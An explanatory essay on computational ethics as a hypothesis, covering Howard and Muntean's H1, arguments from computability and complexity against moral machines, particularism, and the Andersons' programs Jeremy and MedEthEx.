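# Computational ethics as a hypothesis: can moral decision making be simulated, implemented or extended by computation?

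## What does the hypothesis claim?

Computational ethics, as the philosophers Don Howard and Ioan Muntean define it, is the hypothesis that some computational technique can simulate, implement or extend our moral decision making. A moral decision is a choice about how to act when moral considerations bear on it, such as whether to report a colleague or which patient to treat first. Software already plays a part in some of these choices. Kidney exchanges use algorithms to match donors with patients, and the engineers of self-driving cars and care robots must decide in advance what the machine will do when someone may get hurt. Researchers in machine ethics study whether a machine could ever make such a choice itself. Segun (2020), in *From machine ethics to computational ethics*, traces the field's name to a 1987 article by Mitchell Waldrop.

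Howard and Muntean labelled their hypothesis H1 in slides for a talk in February 2015, and developed the position at length in a book chapter, *Artificial Moral Cognition* (2017). In the chapter, they propose a machine that would read records of human behaviour, find moral patterns in them and sort new behaviour by those patterns. Such a machine would be an artificial moral agent, the usual term for a machine that makes moral decisions, or is built to make them, without a person deciding each case.

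The other three hypotheses concern design. According to H2, the designer should start from the agent's character and lasting dispositions, not from a test of single acts. H3 is a preference for learning from particular cases over applying general principles. H4 is a preference for "soft" computing, which tolerates imprecision and improves by trial, over "hard" computing, which uses exact rules. Howard and Muntean have in mind neural networks, which adjust themselves to fit examples, and evolutionary algorithms, which produce better solutions from a population of worse ones.

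H1 neither implies nor requires any of its companion hypotheses. If a programmer wrote forty explicit rules that matched people's decisions well, this would support H1 and somewhat weaken the case for H3 and H4. In the notes to *Artificial Moral Cognition*, Howard and Muntean already treat the hypotheses as separable. They say that Marcello Guarini, who trained neural networks on cases of killing in 2006, used H3 explicitly and H2 only in part.

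### Simulate, implement, extend

The three verbs in H1 can each be read in several ways. The definitions below are one interpretation, chosen so that each verb calls for a different kind of evidence. The same example illustrates all three. Ana has promised a friend that she will be at his flat at noon to help him move. At ten to twelve she passes a stranger sitting on the kerb, dizzy and alone, who asks her to stay until his daughter arrives. If she stays, she breaks her promise.

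A program *simulates* moral decision making if its outputs match or predict people's moral decisions. For example, a program simulates Ana if it takes in a description of the kerb, the promise and the hour, and returns "stay" when she would stay and "go" when she would go. It can use any method, including looking up the answer in a table of her past choices. A good match does not imply that the program has decided anything.

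To *implement* moral decision making is to reproduce, in another material, the functional organisation by which people make moral decisions. Functional organisation is the pattern of causes and effects among a system's states, whatever those states are made of. Suppose Ana notices the man's distress, remembers a promise that inclines her against staying, guesses how much her friend will mind, and decides to stay out of concern for the stranger. Her decision persists, keeping her on the kerb for half an hour and leading her to apologise that evening. An implementation would need states that play all these roles and affect one another as hers do. The look-up table has no such states, even if it never gives a wrong answer. Whether the right organisation is enough to make something a moral agent is a separate question. Moral functionalism holds that it is, and Howard and Muntean defend a version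 of that view.

To *extend* moral decision making is to apply it to new cases, improve its quality or add a new kind of decider. An app might improve Ana's decision by reminding her that she could phone her friend and ask for an extra hour. A dispatch system that weighed ten thousand appointments against ten thousand emergencies would handle cases too large for any person to keep in mind. If a care robot on its way to an appointment met the man on the kerb and itself chose to stay, it would be a new kind of decider. The robot example raises the same difficulties as implementation because the machine must really decide, but the app example raises almost none of them.

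A system can simulate moral decision making without implementing it, as the look-up table shows. It can also implement moral decision making without simulating any particular person. Ana's brother makes moral decisions through much the same mental processes as she does, yet he would have walked on. A machine could in principle be like him, making real moral decisions but predicting Ana's poorly. Extension requires neither simulation nor implementation, since an aid to thought may improve a decision without predicting it or making it.

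Other authors use "simulation" differently. *The Role of Cognitive Architectures in the Modelling of Human Virtue*, an essay in the ISCAST Journal, uses it for a human-like computational approach, and uses "replication" for the lesser achievement that engineers may end up with if they don't study how human minds are organised. A program that matched Ana's choices by looking them up in a table would simulate her under the definition above, but would at best replicate her in the essay's terms. Anyone comparing results across this literature has to check which sense each paper uses.

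### What the word "or" does

H1 joins its verbs with "or". Write S for the claim that some technique can simulate our moral decision making, I for the claim that some technique can implement it, and E for the claim that some technique can extend it. H1 is then

S ∨ I ∨ E

and it is true if any one of the three is true. A critic who wants to refute it has to defeat all three. The word "some" makes the critic's task harder still, because the failure of every existing technique leaves open the ones that nobody has invented.

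A claim of this form is easy to support and very hard to refute, and on the loosest reading H1 is already true. The rule "keep your promise unless someone may come to harm" will match many people's choices in many cases. A phone checklist that prompts a nurse to ask what the patient wants will sometimes lead to a better decision. Neither result would have been surprising in 1950. How interesting H1 is depends on the terms it leaves open. "Our" could refer to one person, one culture or everybody. "Moral decision making" could cover every decision or only a class of regular, predictable ones. H1 also sets no standard for how close a match must be to count as simulation.

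For this reason S, I and E are better treated as three hypotheses, each with its own standard of success. Otherwise people would mistake evidence for S, the easiest of the three to support, for evidence that machines make moral decisions. The evidence for S is usually a program's agreement with a set of human answers. If that agreement established S, H1 would also be true, but only because S is.

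### Input, output and procedure

An algorithm, in the narrow sense, is a finite list of exact steps that turns an input into an output, such as long division. *Computational ethics* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) uses the word more broadly, to include mathematical models and processes that adapt by learning from data. H1 requires this broad sense, in which a neural network that learned from examples counts as algorithmic even if nobody can state in a sentence what it learned. The objection that ethics is not a set of rules might therefore be enough against a hypothesis that used the narrow sense, but it has little force by itself against H1.

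In Ana's case the input is a description of her situation, *x*, and the output is her choice to stay or to go, *f*(*x*). To simulate Ana is to find an algorithm whose output agrees with *f*(*x*) over some range of situations. This notation leaves out how *x* is produced. Ana had to notice that the man was dizzy and not merely resting, and that his being alone mattered while the colour of his coat did not. Klein raises this objection to Howard and Muntean's chapter in a review of *Philosophy and Computing*, the volume that contains it. Their demonstration, a set of networks that learned to sort lifeboat dilemmas, had variables for women, men, children and elderly people, but none for race or marital status. Klein thinks this was a reasonable place to begin, but argues that the choice of variables already embodies deep moral commitments and that part of our moral skill is picking the relevant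 factors out of an ambiguous scene. If a program is given a finished *x*, a person has already done some of the moral thinking.

David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision in the 1970s, distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that turns inputs into outputs, and illustrated them with a cash register. The top level covers what the machine computes and why. A cash register adds, because addition is the right way to combine prices. The middle level covers the procedure and notation it uses, such as adding decimal digits from the right and carrying. The bottom level covers the material that carries out the procedure, such as brass wheels or silicon. Two registers can both add prices while using different procedures, notations and materials.

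Marr's levels help to define the three verbs. Simulating moral decision making means matching it at the top level, which is what is computed, over whatever range of cases one tests. Implementing it requires a match at the middle level too, which is the procedure, but the material at the bottom level can differ. (Marr called the bottom level "implementation", but in H1 the verb concerns the procedure at least as much as the material.) Extending it changes what the system computes, the range of inputs over which it computes, or who does the computing.

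Howard and Muntean rely on a similar division when they point out, in a note, that scientists often study one level and treat everything beneath it as a black box. But the philosopher Michael Rescorla, whose chapter in the same volume Klein also reviews, argues that a division into levels works well for artefacts because people designed them that way. He argues that such a neat division is hard to find in natural systems, and that many models in computational neuroscience have no obvious middle layer of symbols and rules. If human moral thinking is like that, the demand that a machine share our procedure becomes less clear, because we would first have to settle how finely to describe the procedure. Ana's could be described as anything from the five steps above to the firing of particular neurons.

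### Judgments, decisions and what people ought to do

H1 is about decisions, which differ from judgments. A moral judgment is a verdict that an act is right, wrong or permissible. Ana may judge that she ought to stay and still hurry off because she dreads her friend's temper. She may also stay without reaching any verdict. Researchers can collect verdicts far more easily than acts, so much of the evidence people offer for H1 is about judgment.

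Howard and Muntean's work involves both moral judgment and moral decision. *A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)* (2016) describes an agent that learns to classify actions as morally right, wrong or neutral, which is judgment, and that should then predict behaviour consistent with its training examples, which is closer to decision. Yet in the notes to *Artificial Moral Cognition* they call moral judgment, moral reasoning and above all moral justification "harder to capture" in any model of this type. They add that a justification may be a story the agent constructs after acting. The two positions are consistent if a full moral judgment requires that the agent could defend the label "wrong" with reasons. That view is plausible, but it means that a program's success at labelling acts is weaker evidence of moral judgment than the labels make it seem.

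Descriptive ethics studies the moral beliefs and behaviour that people actually have, while normative ethics studies what is in fact right and wrong. The function *f* above is descriptive because it gives what Ana does. One could define another function, *g*, that gives what she ought to do, and the two may differ whenever she is tired, frightened or mistaken. Simulation concerns only *f*, so a perfect simulation of a cruel person would make cruel choices. A claim of extension, such as that the app improved the quality of Ana's decision, relies on *g*, or at least on some standard that her unaided choice failed to meet. Counting matches with her past behaviour cannot supply such a standard.

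### Two other uses of the name

The phrase "computational ethics" can also refer to a field of work rather than a hypothesis. Segun defines it as the project of computing ethics, meaning the practical work of writing and testing algorithms by which an artificial system might make ethical decisions. Segun wants to separate this work from three related fields. Computer ethics deals with how professionals and the public should use computers. Robot ethics deals with how people should design, use and treat robots. Machine ethics, in Segun's account, deals with the theory of ethical machines, including which moral principles they might follow and whether they could be agents. Segun acknowledges that many authors use "machine ethics" and "computational ethics" interchangeably, and the two terms are still not clearly separated. *Computational Machine Ethics* (2025), by Zhong, Song and colleagues,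 surveys much the same engineering work under a name that combines them.

Segun's project can succeed or fail, but unlike a hypothesis it isn't true or false. It could succeed without simulating human beings. A team might program a robot to follow a version of utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone, and be content when the robot disagreed with most people. Of "simulate", "implement" and "extend", the project needs only "extend", in the sense of creating a new kind of decision maker.

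Awad and colleagues describe computational ethics as a research framework modeled on Marr's computational study of vision. Its two goals are to inform the engineering of ethical AI systems and to describe human moral judgment and decision making in computational terms. Its central process is a computational version of reflective equilibrium, the practice of revising principles and judgments about cases against each other until they agree. Their kidney exchange example shows why they want to pursue both goals together. An exchange could aim for the largest number of transplants, but several matchings may reach that number and give the kidneys to different people. To choose among them, the programmer needs a further criterion from ethicists or the public, stated precisely enough to program.

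In Awad and colleagues' other example, people learn from the machine. A hospital trains an algorithm on the decisions of its triage officers, the clinicians who ration beds and ventilators in a crisis, and the algorithm reveals factors that the officers did not know they were using. Simulation here is a research tool. Awad and colleagues assume that moral theories can be stated as algorithms, which is close to what is in question in H1. Decades of failure within their framework would be evidence against H1, while successes would support it, mostly by supporting S.

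### The "no-go" argument

Howard and Muntean set H1 against what they call a "no-go" argument, which runs as follows.

1. Machines lack personhood, consciousness, free will or intentionality (the capacity of a thought to be about something).
2. Moral decisions are not computable.
3. Therefore computational ethics is impossible.

Premises 1 and 2 are separate objections rather than steps in a single proof. One is about what machines are and the other is about what moral decisions are, and either could be true while the other was false. A machine with no inner life might still return the right answer every time. And if moral decisions are not computable, making a computer conscious would not by itself provide an algorithm for them.

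The objection from missing attributes needs an unstated premise, that nothing can make a moral decision without these attributes. Even with that premise, the conclusion is only that machines do not make moral decisions. This would rule out implementation, including the robot that decides for itself. It would not rule out simulation, because a table of Ana's choices need not be conscious to be accurate, and it would not rule out the phone app. James Moor's classification of ethical agents, which Segun sets out, allows for this difference. An "explicit" ethical agent works out the best action in a dilemma from ethical principles. A "full" ethical agent does this too and also has features such as consciousness, intentionality and free will. Accepting all of premise 1 therefore rules out full ethical agents but not explicit ones.

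The list in premise 1 also tends to obscure that an agent can have some of these attributes without the others. In *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023), Gudmunsen argues that a moral agent must be intentional, autonomous and responsive to moral reasons but need not be conscious, and that present artificial agents normally fail to meet even these requirements. A defender of H1 could grant that no machine is conscious, deny that this matters, and still find it hard to show that a machine can respond to moral reasons.

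The objection from computability has wider consequences. A function is computable if some algorithm gives the correct output for every input in a finite number of steps. If *f* is not computable, no program can match Ana in every possible situation, which rules out a complete simulation of her and any implementation that runs on an ordinary computer. Partial success would still be possible, because a program can agree with an uncomputable function in a very large number of cases. Computers could also still aid a human decider in every way they otherwise could. H1 as written could therefore be true even if *f* is not computable.

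Howard and Muntean commit themselves to much more than H1, because they make a claim about how human beings decide, not only about what some technique can achieve. As Klein reports their reasoning, our moral decision processes must be effectively computable, so any obstacle to moral machines is a difficulty in finding the right decision procedure, and machine learning has overcome apparent barriers of that sort in other fields.

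## Can moral decisions be computed at all?

Howard and Muntean's claim that our moral decision processes are computable would follow from computationalism, the view that all thinking is computation. In Davenport's version of this view (*Moral Mechanisms*, 2014), a thinker runs a model of its surroundings, uses it to try out possible actions, and picks the one most likely to serve its goals. The model specifies causes and effects but not the material, so it could run in neurons or in silicon. Davenport argues that if human thought is computation, and moral thought is part of human thought, then a machine could in principle carry out moral thought. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to hold that morality needs something peculiar to our biology, and Davenport accepts that if it does, computationalism is false.

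Davenport looks for a biological ingredient that moral decision making might require and doesn't find one. Pain is the most promising candidate. People born unable to feel it often break bones without noticing, and they reach adulthood only with very close support from their families. Davenport infers that an agent needs something that serves the same function as pain, but he sees no reason why it must be biological. He is more cautious about consciousness. He admits that computationalism has no immediate explanation of why experience feels like anything, but adds that no other scientific theory has one either. He also argues that moral behaviour depends on how agents treat each other, regardless of what they feel.

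The argument is valid, but Davenport gives its first premise little independent support. He cites his own earlier defence of computationalism and otherwise considers only one kind of counterexample. His point that pain has a function will not persuade a critic who doubts that thinking is computation.

For simulation (H1), however, it would be enough to assume that Ana's brain follows laws that a computer can work out with sufficient precision. A program could then compute what she will do at the kerb even if her brain is not a computer, just as an astronomer can compute a planet's path without supposing that the planet computes anything. If chance events in her brain sometimes affect her choice, the program could match only the probabilities of her choices. Implementation needs the stronger assumption that a computer can have the same functional organisation as Ana.

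### A table of verdicts

Computability is a weak requirement. If each case in a finite set has a fixed verdict, a program can store the verdicts in a table and look them up, so the function from cases to verdicts is computable. This is true even if the verdicts were chosen at random.

Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, applies this point to machines that follow rules. If the machine has the right act in store for every possible input, it can answer in constant time, meaning that the time does not grow with the number of cases. But somebody must first fill in the table correctly, and the machine must recognise which row it is in. The table may also be too big to exist. If 300 yes-or-no features described a situation, it would need 2^300 rows, or about 2 × 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. (Whether a machine that only looked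 up its answers would be thinking is the question behind the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary table-driven talker.)

To show that some class of moral decisions is not computable, a critic must show that the class contains infinitely many cases and prove that no single program gets them all right.

### The engineer and the railway switch

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) give such a proof in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, working towards it through variations on the trolley problem. In the first, a runaway trolley will hit either children or workers, so there is no good choice. In the next two there is a better choice, but nobody could know which it is. In one, a villain at the switch is about to change her mind, and in the other, the lever she is pulling has rusted solid. In the fourth variation, a wrong decision can no longer be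 excused by the lack of a good choice or by unknowable facts.

The villain, apparently reformed, has written the software for an automatic railway switch, and she hands over the source code. A guard must detain her until he has checked whether the software would ever, on any sequence of signals, send a train onto a track where people are working. If it would, he should keep her in custody; otherwise, he should let her go. The question has one right answer, the guard has all the information, and nothing depends on chance.

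The proof relies on the halting problem. Some programs finish and others run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program and every input, which of the two will happen:

1. Suppose that an algorithm A could always tell.
2. Use A to build a program D. Given the code of any program, D asks A whether that program would halt when run on its own code. If A answers yes, D loops for ever. If A answers no, D halts.
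3. Run D on its own code. If D halts, then A answered yes, so D loops for ever. If D loops for ever, then A answered no, so D halts. Both are contradictions, so A cannot exist.

Englert and colleagues then turn questions about halting into questions about the engineer. Take any program B and any input *y*. She could write switch software that does the following:

1. It receives a sequence of *n* signals.
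2. It simulates the first *n* steps of B running on *y*.
3. If B has halted by then, it sends the train onto the workers' track. If not, it sends the train onto the free track.

This software always stops, after a time proportional to *n*. Some sequence of signals makes it kill someone if and only if B halts on *y*. Releasing the engineer is therefore wrong if and only if B halts on *y*, so an algorithm that judged every such case correctly would solve the halting problem. If B searches for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture about whole numbers and halts when it finds one, the guard has to settle the conjecture to know whether to release the engineer.

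The theorem implies that every algorithm gets some case wrong or never answers it. No single case defeats every algorithm, because one of two trivial programs, "hold her" and "release her", is always correct. A guard who tests the software on longer and longer sequences of signals will eventually expose it if it is malicious. If it is safe, he may go on testing for ever while an innocent woman stays in the cell.

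The moral rule in the story, "Detain her if and only if the code is dangerous", is simple. No algorithm can settle whether the code is dangerous, but that is a factual question about the code. Telling a clerk to pay an invoice if and only if program B never halts would create an equally undecidable problem in accountancy.

One reply is that people can't judge all these cases either. Englert and colleagues deliberately make no claim about what a human guard could do. To use their theorem to separate people from machines, a critic would have to show that people can solve every instance of the halting problem, which nobody has done. The theorem is also about what the guard ought to do (*g*), while H1's claim of simulation is about what people actually do (*f*). A real guard would probably read the code for a day, ask a colleague and then decide, and a program could predict this without solving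 the halting problem.

Englert and colleagues accept that the hard cases may be rare and contrived, but point out that a "typical" program is surprisingly difficult to define. To get around the problem for real weapons and robots, they recommend that the manufacturer supply a computer-checkable mathematical proof that the software meets its specification. Checking a finished proof takes a finite amount of time, even when the search for one might never end. Under this policy, an inspector will reject some safe software because nobody has a proof for it.

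A related result, Rice's theorem, is that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have that property or none do. Obeying a set of laws or ethical rules looks like such a property. *Impossibility Results for Online Verification* (2021) points out that robots do not quite fit the theorem, because they interact with their surroundings and always produce an action in finite time, so any impossibility result for them needs its own proof. Such results limit what an inspector can establish about a robot in advance, but they don't show that the robot will choose badly.

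Passamonti (2024) argues that machines which infer their moral principles from the bottom up cannot replicate human moral reasoning, because the halting problem limits how far a machine can reflect on its own reasoning. It is doubtful that this limit distinguishes machines from people. A designer can set a deadline for reflection that might otherwise never end, and people also have to decide by deadlines.

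### How fast the work grows

Many moral problems have finitely many options, so a program could in principle solve them by checking every one. The question is then how long it would take. Suppose that a district nurse works down a list of forty patients and decides, for each in turn, whether to visit that day. Forty successive yes-or-no choices give

2^40 = 1,099,511,627,776

possible plans, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer that assessed a billion plans a second would need 18 minutes to find the best. With sixty patients it would need about 37 years (Stenseke gives 37 billion years for a sum of this size, which is a slip), and with a hundred patients about 40 trillion years.

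These numbers depend on an assumption about how the visits interact. If each visit does a fixed amount of good whatever else the nurse does, she can decide on each patient separately, with forty comparisons. If a visit's value depends only on whether she made the one before it, she has four combinations for each of 39 neighbouring pairs, or 156 in all. She needs to examine all 1.1 trillion plans only if any set of visits may affect the value of any other, because then any plan she skipped could be the best.

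Computer scientists count a problem as tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as *n*² or *n*³. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP. A PSPACE-complete problem is among the hardest that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Nearly all computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time solution, but no one has proved it.

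Stenseke gathers results of this kind for the three main families of moral theory. Consequentialism judges acts by their outcomes, deontology judges them by duties and rules, and virtue ethics is about good character.

| Decision problem | Difficulty | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| **Consequentialist** | | |
| Pick the best single act | Time grows in line with the number of acts | An oracle gives each act's value in one step |
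| Pick the best combination of *n* acts | 2^*n* steps, or about *n*! if order matters | The same oracle, and any acts may interact |
| Work out how probable an outcome is | NP-hard, even approximately | No limit on how densely causes connect |
| Plan ahead while seeing only part of the situation | PSPACE-complete, and undecidable with no end date | The machine must find the optimal policy |
| **Duty-based** | | |
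| Apply a stored rule | Constant time | Someone has stored the right act for every situation |
| Check acts against everyone's preferences | Acts × preferences × people | The machine already knows the preferences |
| Find stable rules with the greatest joint benefit | NP-hard, even approximately | Each person follows self-interest in a known game |
| **Virtue-based** | | |
| Learn to classify acts from examples | Polynomial to NP-hard, depending on the kind of rule | New cases resemble the examples |

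The consequentialist problems get harder as the machine can rely less on the oracle. Without the oracle, it has to estimate what each act will cause, and the world may change in the meantime. Stenseke's example is a kindergarten with fewer carers than children. When no carer is watching a child, information about that child goes out of date, and the child may be misbehaving. Finding the best way to divide the carers' attention is at least as hard as any PSPACE problem. So is determining whether the best policy achieves anything at all, which rules out a guaranteed approximation.

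Duty-based principles seem to need much less computation than utilitarianism. Stenseke reports a 2020 analysis by Lindner and colleagues in which the time needed to check a plan against duty-based principles grows linearly with the plan's length, while the same check for utilitarianism is PSPACE-complete. This is partly because someone has already done the work of finding the rules. Applying a rule can also require information that is hard to collect. Under the Golden Rule, testing two acts against five preferences for each of eight billion people takes 80 billion steps, which the nurse's computer could finish in 80 seconds, but finding out those preferences would take longer.

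Some duty-based theories require not only that people obey rules, but that everyone would have reason to follow them. Stenseke models this with game theory. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy. Finding the equilibrium with the greatest joint benefit is NP-hard. If people share a signal, as drivers share a traffic light, a computer can find some stable arrangement in polynomial time, but finding the best one is still NP-hard in nearly every class of game that has a compact description.

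For virtue ethics, Stenseke analyses only the capacity to learn, since a full account of character would need a computational description of a human being. A standard result in learning theory gives a number of examples that is enough to learn from:

*n* = (1/ε) × ln(|H|/δ)

Here |H| is the number of rules that the learner considers, ε is the highest error rate allowed on new cases, and δ is the chance that the learner exceeds it. Suppose that a machine has to learn which acts are courageous, and that the correct rule is among a million candidates. For a 99% chance of an error rate no higher than 5%, it needs only (1/0.05) × ln(1,000,000/0.01), or about 370 labelled acts. But the formula leaves out the work of finding a rule that fits the examples, which is NP-hard for some kinds of rule. When some labels are wrong, it is NP-hard even to find the best rule that adds up weighted features and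 compares the total with a threshold.

Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, which is right if "perfect" means finding the exact best answer to every problem, including the hardest ones. The same limits would rule out perfect moral people. Stenseke also notes that the classical utilitarians Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick offered their principle as a standard for judging acts, not a procedure for choosing them, and a standard can be correct even if nobody has time to apply it.

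The complexity results matter less for H1 than they first seem to. Stenseke proposes a "Moral Tractability Thesis", which holds that human moral thinking must itself be tractable, though he warns that any lesson for human morality rests on speculative assumptions. The thesis is plausible for ordinary decisions. Ana decides at the kerb within a few minutes, and her brain does not compare a trillion plans in that time. If the thesis holds for such decisions, the function that a simulation has to match is tractable. The complexity results are a bigger problem for one kind of extension, in which a machine would improve on us by working out the best act in every case.

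### Settling for less than the best

A machine could instead use an approximation algorithm, which guarantees a solution within a known distance of the best one. Polynomial-time approximation algorithms exist for many NP-hard problems, but not for several of those in the table, unless widely held beliefs about NP are wrong. Even where they exist, their solutions may be much worse than the best one. Stenseke imagines a dilemma in which the best solution has a moral value of 100 and the best approximation a value of 50. If those units were lives, someone would have to make a further moral judgment, beyond the mathematics, about whether losing half of them was acceptable.

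Even if morality requires only a permissible plan, one that reaches some threshold score, finding out whether such a plan exists is in the worst case about as hard as finding out how good the best plan is. If the nurse had a fast way to tell whether any plan reached a given score, she could try higher and lower scores until she closed in on the highest possible one. The problem becomes easy only when the threshold is so low that many plans pass.

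People usually solve this problem with rules of thumb. The nurse can apply the rule "Visit anyone who lives alone and has a fever" in one pass through her list. Stenseke worries that such rules rest on "optimistic conservatism", the hope that a habit has survived because it works. Checking that hope would require comparing the rule with its alternatives, which brings back the calculation the rule was meant to avoid.

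Yet limited computing power can sometimes lead to better outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, though both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If they know that they will play exactly *n* rounds, each expects betrayal in the last round, and therefore in the one before it, and so on back to the first. Stenseke cites a 1985 result by Neyman that cooperation can be stable between players whose memories are too small to count to *n*, whereas more powerful reasoners would conclude that they should betray each other.

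Someone who defends moral machines by appealing to approximations and rules of thumb gives up the claim that the machine does what is best according to the moral theory. This is a problem for an engineer who promised a flawless utilitarian, but not for someone who claims that machines can simulate human moral decision making, because people use rules of thumb too.

### Morality without a rulebook

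Another objection to computing moral decisions is that they can't be reduced to rules. John McDowell argued in 1979 that no set of rules can capture what a virtuous person knows about how to live. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of particularism, holds that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another. In 2015 Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser applied this reasoning to autonomous weapons.

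1. No list of rules captures correct moral judgment.
2. A computer can only follow rules.
3. Therefore no computer can match correct moral judgment.

Dancy's point that the same feature can count for one act and against another does not establish that moral judgment is uncomputable. Pleasure usually counts in favour of an act, but a torturer's pleasure in his work counts against it. Let *p* be the amount of pleasure, and let *s* be 1 if the pleasure comes from someone's suffering and 0 if it does not. Then *p*(1 − 2*s*) is +*p* in the ordinary case and −*p* in the torturer's, so simple arithmetic can represent the reversal. A particularist will answer that there are further exceptions, and exceptions to those, without end. This may well be true, and it would be a serious problem for a programmer who tried to write them all down.

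A trained neural network doesn't need a list of moral rules. Its instructions are only to multiply, add and compare numbers, using values set during training. Guarini's networks sorted cases of killing this way, with no stated moral rule. The argument therefore uses "rule" in two senses. Premise 1 is about moral rules that one person could state and another could apply without any moral sense. Premise 2 is true only if "rules" include instructions for arithmetic. Even if nobody can state the moral rules, it doesn't follow that there is no algorithm.

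The objection would be stronger if correct judgments followed no pattern in the non-moral features of cases. Then a learner could not safely rule anything out in advance. If forty yes-or-no features describe each case, there are 2^(2^40) possible ways to assign verdicts to all the cases. By the formula above, with the same error rate and confidence, the learner would need about 15 trillion examples, although there are only 1.1 trillion different cases. In practice it would have to see nearly every case before it could be trusted with a new one. But children learn to use the word "cruel" from a tiny fraction of that many examples, and then apply it to new cases much as other people do. Human moral judgments must therefore have some pattern that people can learn, even if no one can put it into words.

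It is less certain that a network would learn the same pattern. McDowell drew on Wittgenstein's point that past examples alone never determine how to judge a new case. People judge new cases in similar ways because they share interests, feelings and a sense of which things are alike. A network has only as much of this background as its training supplies, so it could agree with us on every old case and disagree on a new one. Experiments are needed to find out how often that happens.

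*How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025) contains a parable about three robots, two of which go wrong in opposite ways. KantBot follows fixed principles, and it ruins surprise parties because it refuses to lie. AristoMatic learns virtue by watching people. It mistakes reckless thrill-seekers for models of courage, so it rushes into a burning building without the proper equipment and gets in the firefighters' way. Better examples might have helped AristoMatic, though more rules might not have, and to choose those examples someone would have had to know which people were brave.

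## How have machines been built to make moral decisions?

Researchers have built real programs along the lines of the imaginary KantBot and AristoMatic. Some calculate from a principle that a programmer wrote down, and others learn from cases that people have labelled. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, have tried both approaches. Their project site, Machine Ethics, lists their early program Jeremy under 2004.

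### Adding up pleasure

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes Jeremy, a program that applies hedonistic act utilitarianism. On this theory, the right act is the one likely to produce the most net pleasure for everyone it affects. The user enters the possible acts and the people each would affect, then rates each person's pleasure or displeasure from 2 ("very pleasurable") to −2 ("very displeasurable") and its likelihood as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. Jeremy multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds the products for each act and reports the act with the highest total. If two acts tie, the theory counts both as right.

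Jeremy Bentham's list of factors, given in Lander University's philosophy notes, was longer than the program's. It included how long a pleasure lasts, how soon it comes and whether it leads to further pleasures. The program has no separate entry for duration, so a user who cares about it has to factor it into the amount.

Ana could enter her choice at the kerb like this:

| Act | Stranger | Friend | Total |
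|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 | 1.1 |
| Go | −2 × 0.5 = −1.0 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | −0.2 |

Jeremy's answer is to stay. But if she thinks the man is probably just tired, she might enter 1 × 0.5 for the good her company would do him and −2 × 0.2 for the distress of being left. Staying then scores 0 and going scores 0.4, so the answer is to go. Jeremy cannot check which description of the man is right.

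Anderson and colleagues argue that an ideal version of such a program could follow the theory at least as well as a person given the same data, because it would do the sums exactly, count everyone equally and consider every possible act. This is a reasonable claim about arithmetic. They abandoned the theory because it can permit killing one person to save five. If a death counts as −2, a rescue counts as 2, and both are very likely (a probability of 0.8), the killing scores 5 × 1.6 − 1.6 = 6.4. Most ethicists think such a killing is wrong, and Anderson and colleagues require a good theory to agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists. A committed utilitarian would reject that requirement and say we should give up the intuition instead.

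### Learning a principle from agreed cases

The Andersons turned to W. D. Ross, who argued in 1930 that we have several *prima facie* duties, such as keeping promises and preventing harm. A *prima facie* duty binds us unless a stronger duty overrides it. Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty is stronger in a given case. The Andersons wanted a program to work this out from cases on which ethicists already agreed.

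MedEthEx, from 2006, deals with a single dilemma. A competent adult has refused a treatment, and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. An ethicist scores both acts on preventing harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy, from −2 for a serious violation to 2 for full satisfaction. There are 18 possible cases (3 × 3 × 2), because harm and benefit each come in three degrees and the refusal either is or isn't fully autonomous, meaning well informed and free from pressure, pain and irrational fear.

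Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four of them:

1. A patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs. The refusal is fully autonomous, so the worker should accept it.
2. A patient has heard false rumours about a drug that would only ease the symptoms of a virus. The worker should accept, because so little is at stake.
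3. A man with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, having convinced himself that he is free of cancer. The worker should try again.
4. A patient refuses safe surgery to remove a large growth from his face, and the doctor thinks that depression is the reason. The worker should try again.

The program subtracts one act's scores from the other's. In the antibiotic case, accepting is 4 points worse than trying again on harm, 4 points worse on benefit and 3 points better on autonomy. The program then uses inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. The rules must be true for every training case and false for the same case with the two acts swapped. This produces four conditions, any one of which is enough to make an act preferable.

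In plain words, the worker should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and would either cause some harm or deprive the patient of a great benefit. Otherwise the worker should accept it. The table gives the verdicts for refusals that are not fully autonomous. Asterisks mark the training cases.

| Harm from refusing | No benefit lost | Some benefit lost | Great benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
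| None | Accept | Accept* | Try again* |
| Some | Try again | Try again* | Try again |
| Severe | Try again | Try again | Try again |

The program filled in six of these nine cells by itself, along with eight of the nine cases in which the refusal is fully autonomous. A doctor can read the principle and dispute it, which is an advantage over a trained network. However, the correct answers came from two published bioethicists and the project's own ethicist, so at this stage the program's answers had been shown to match only the judgments it had learned from.

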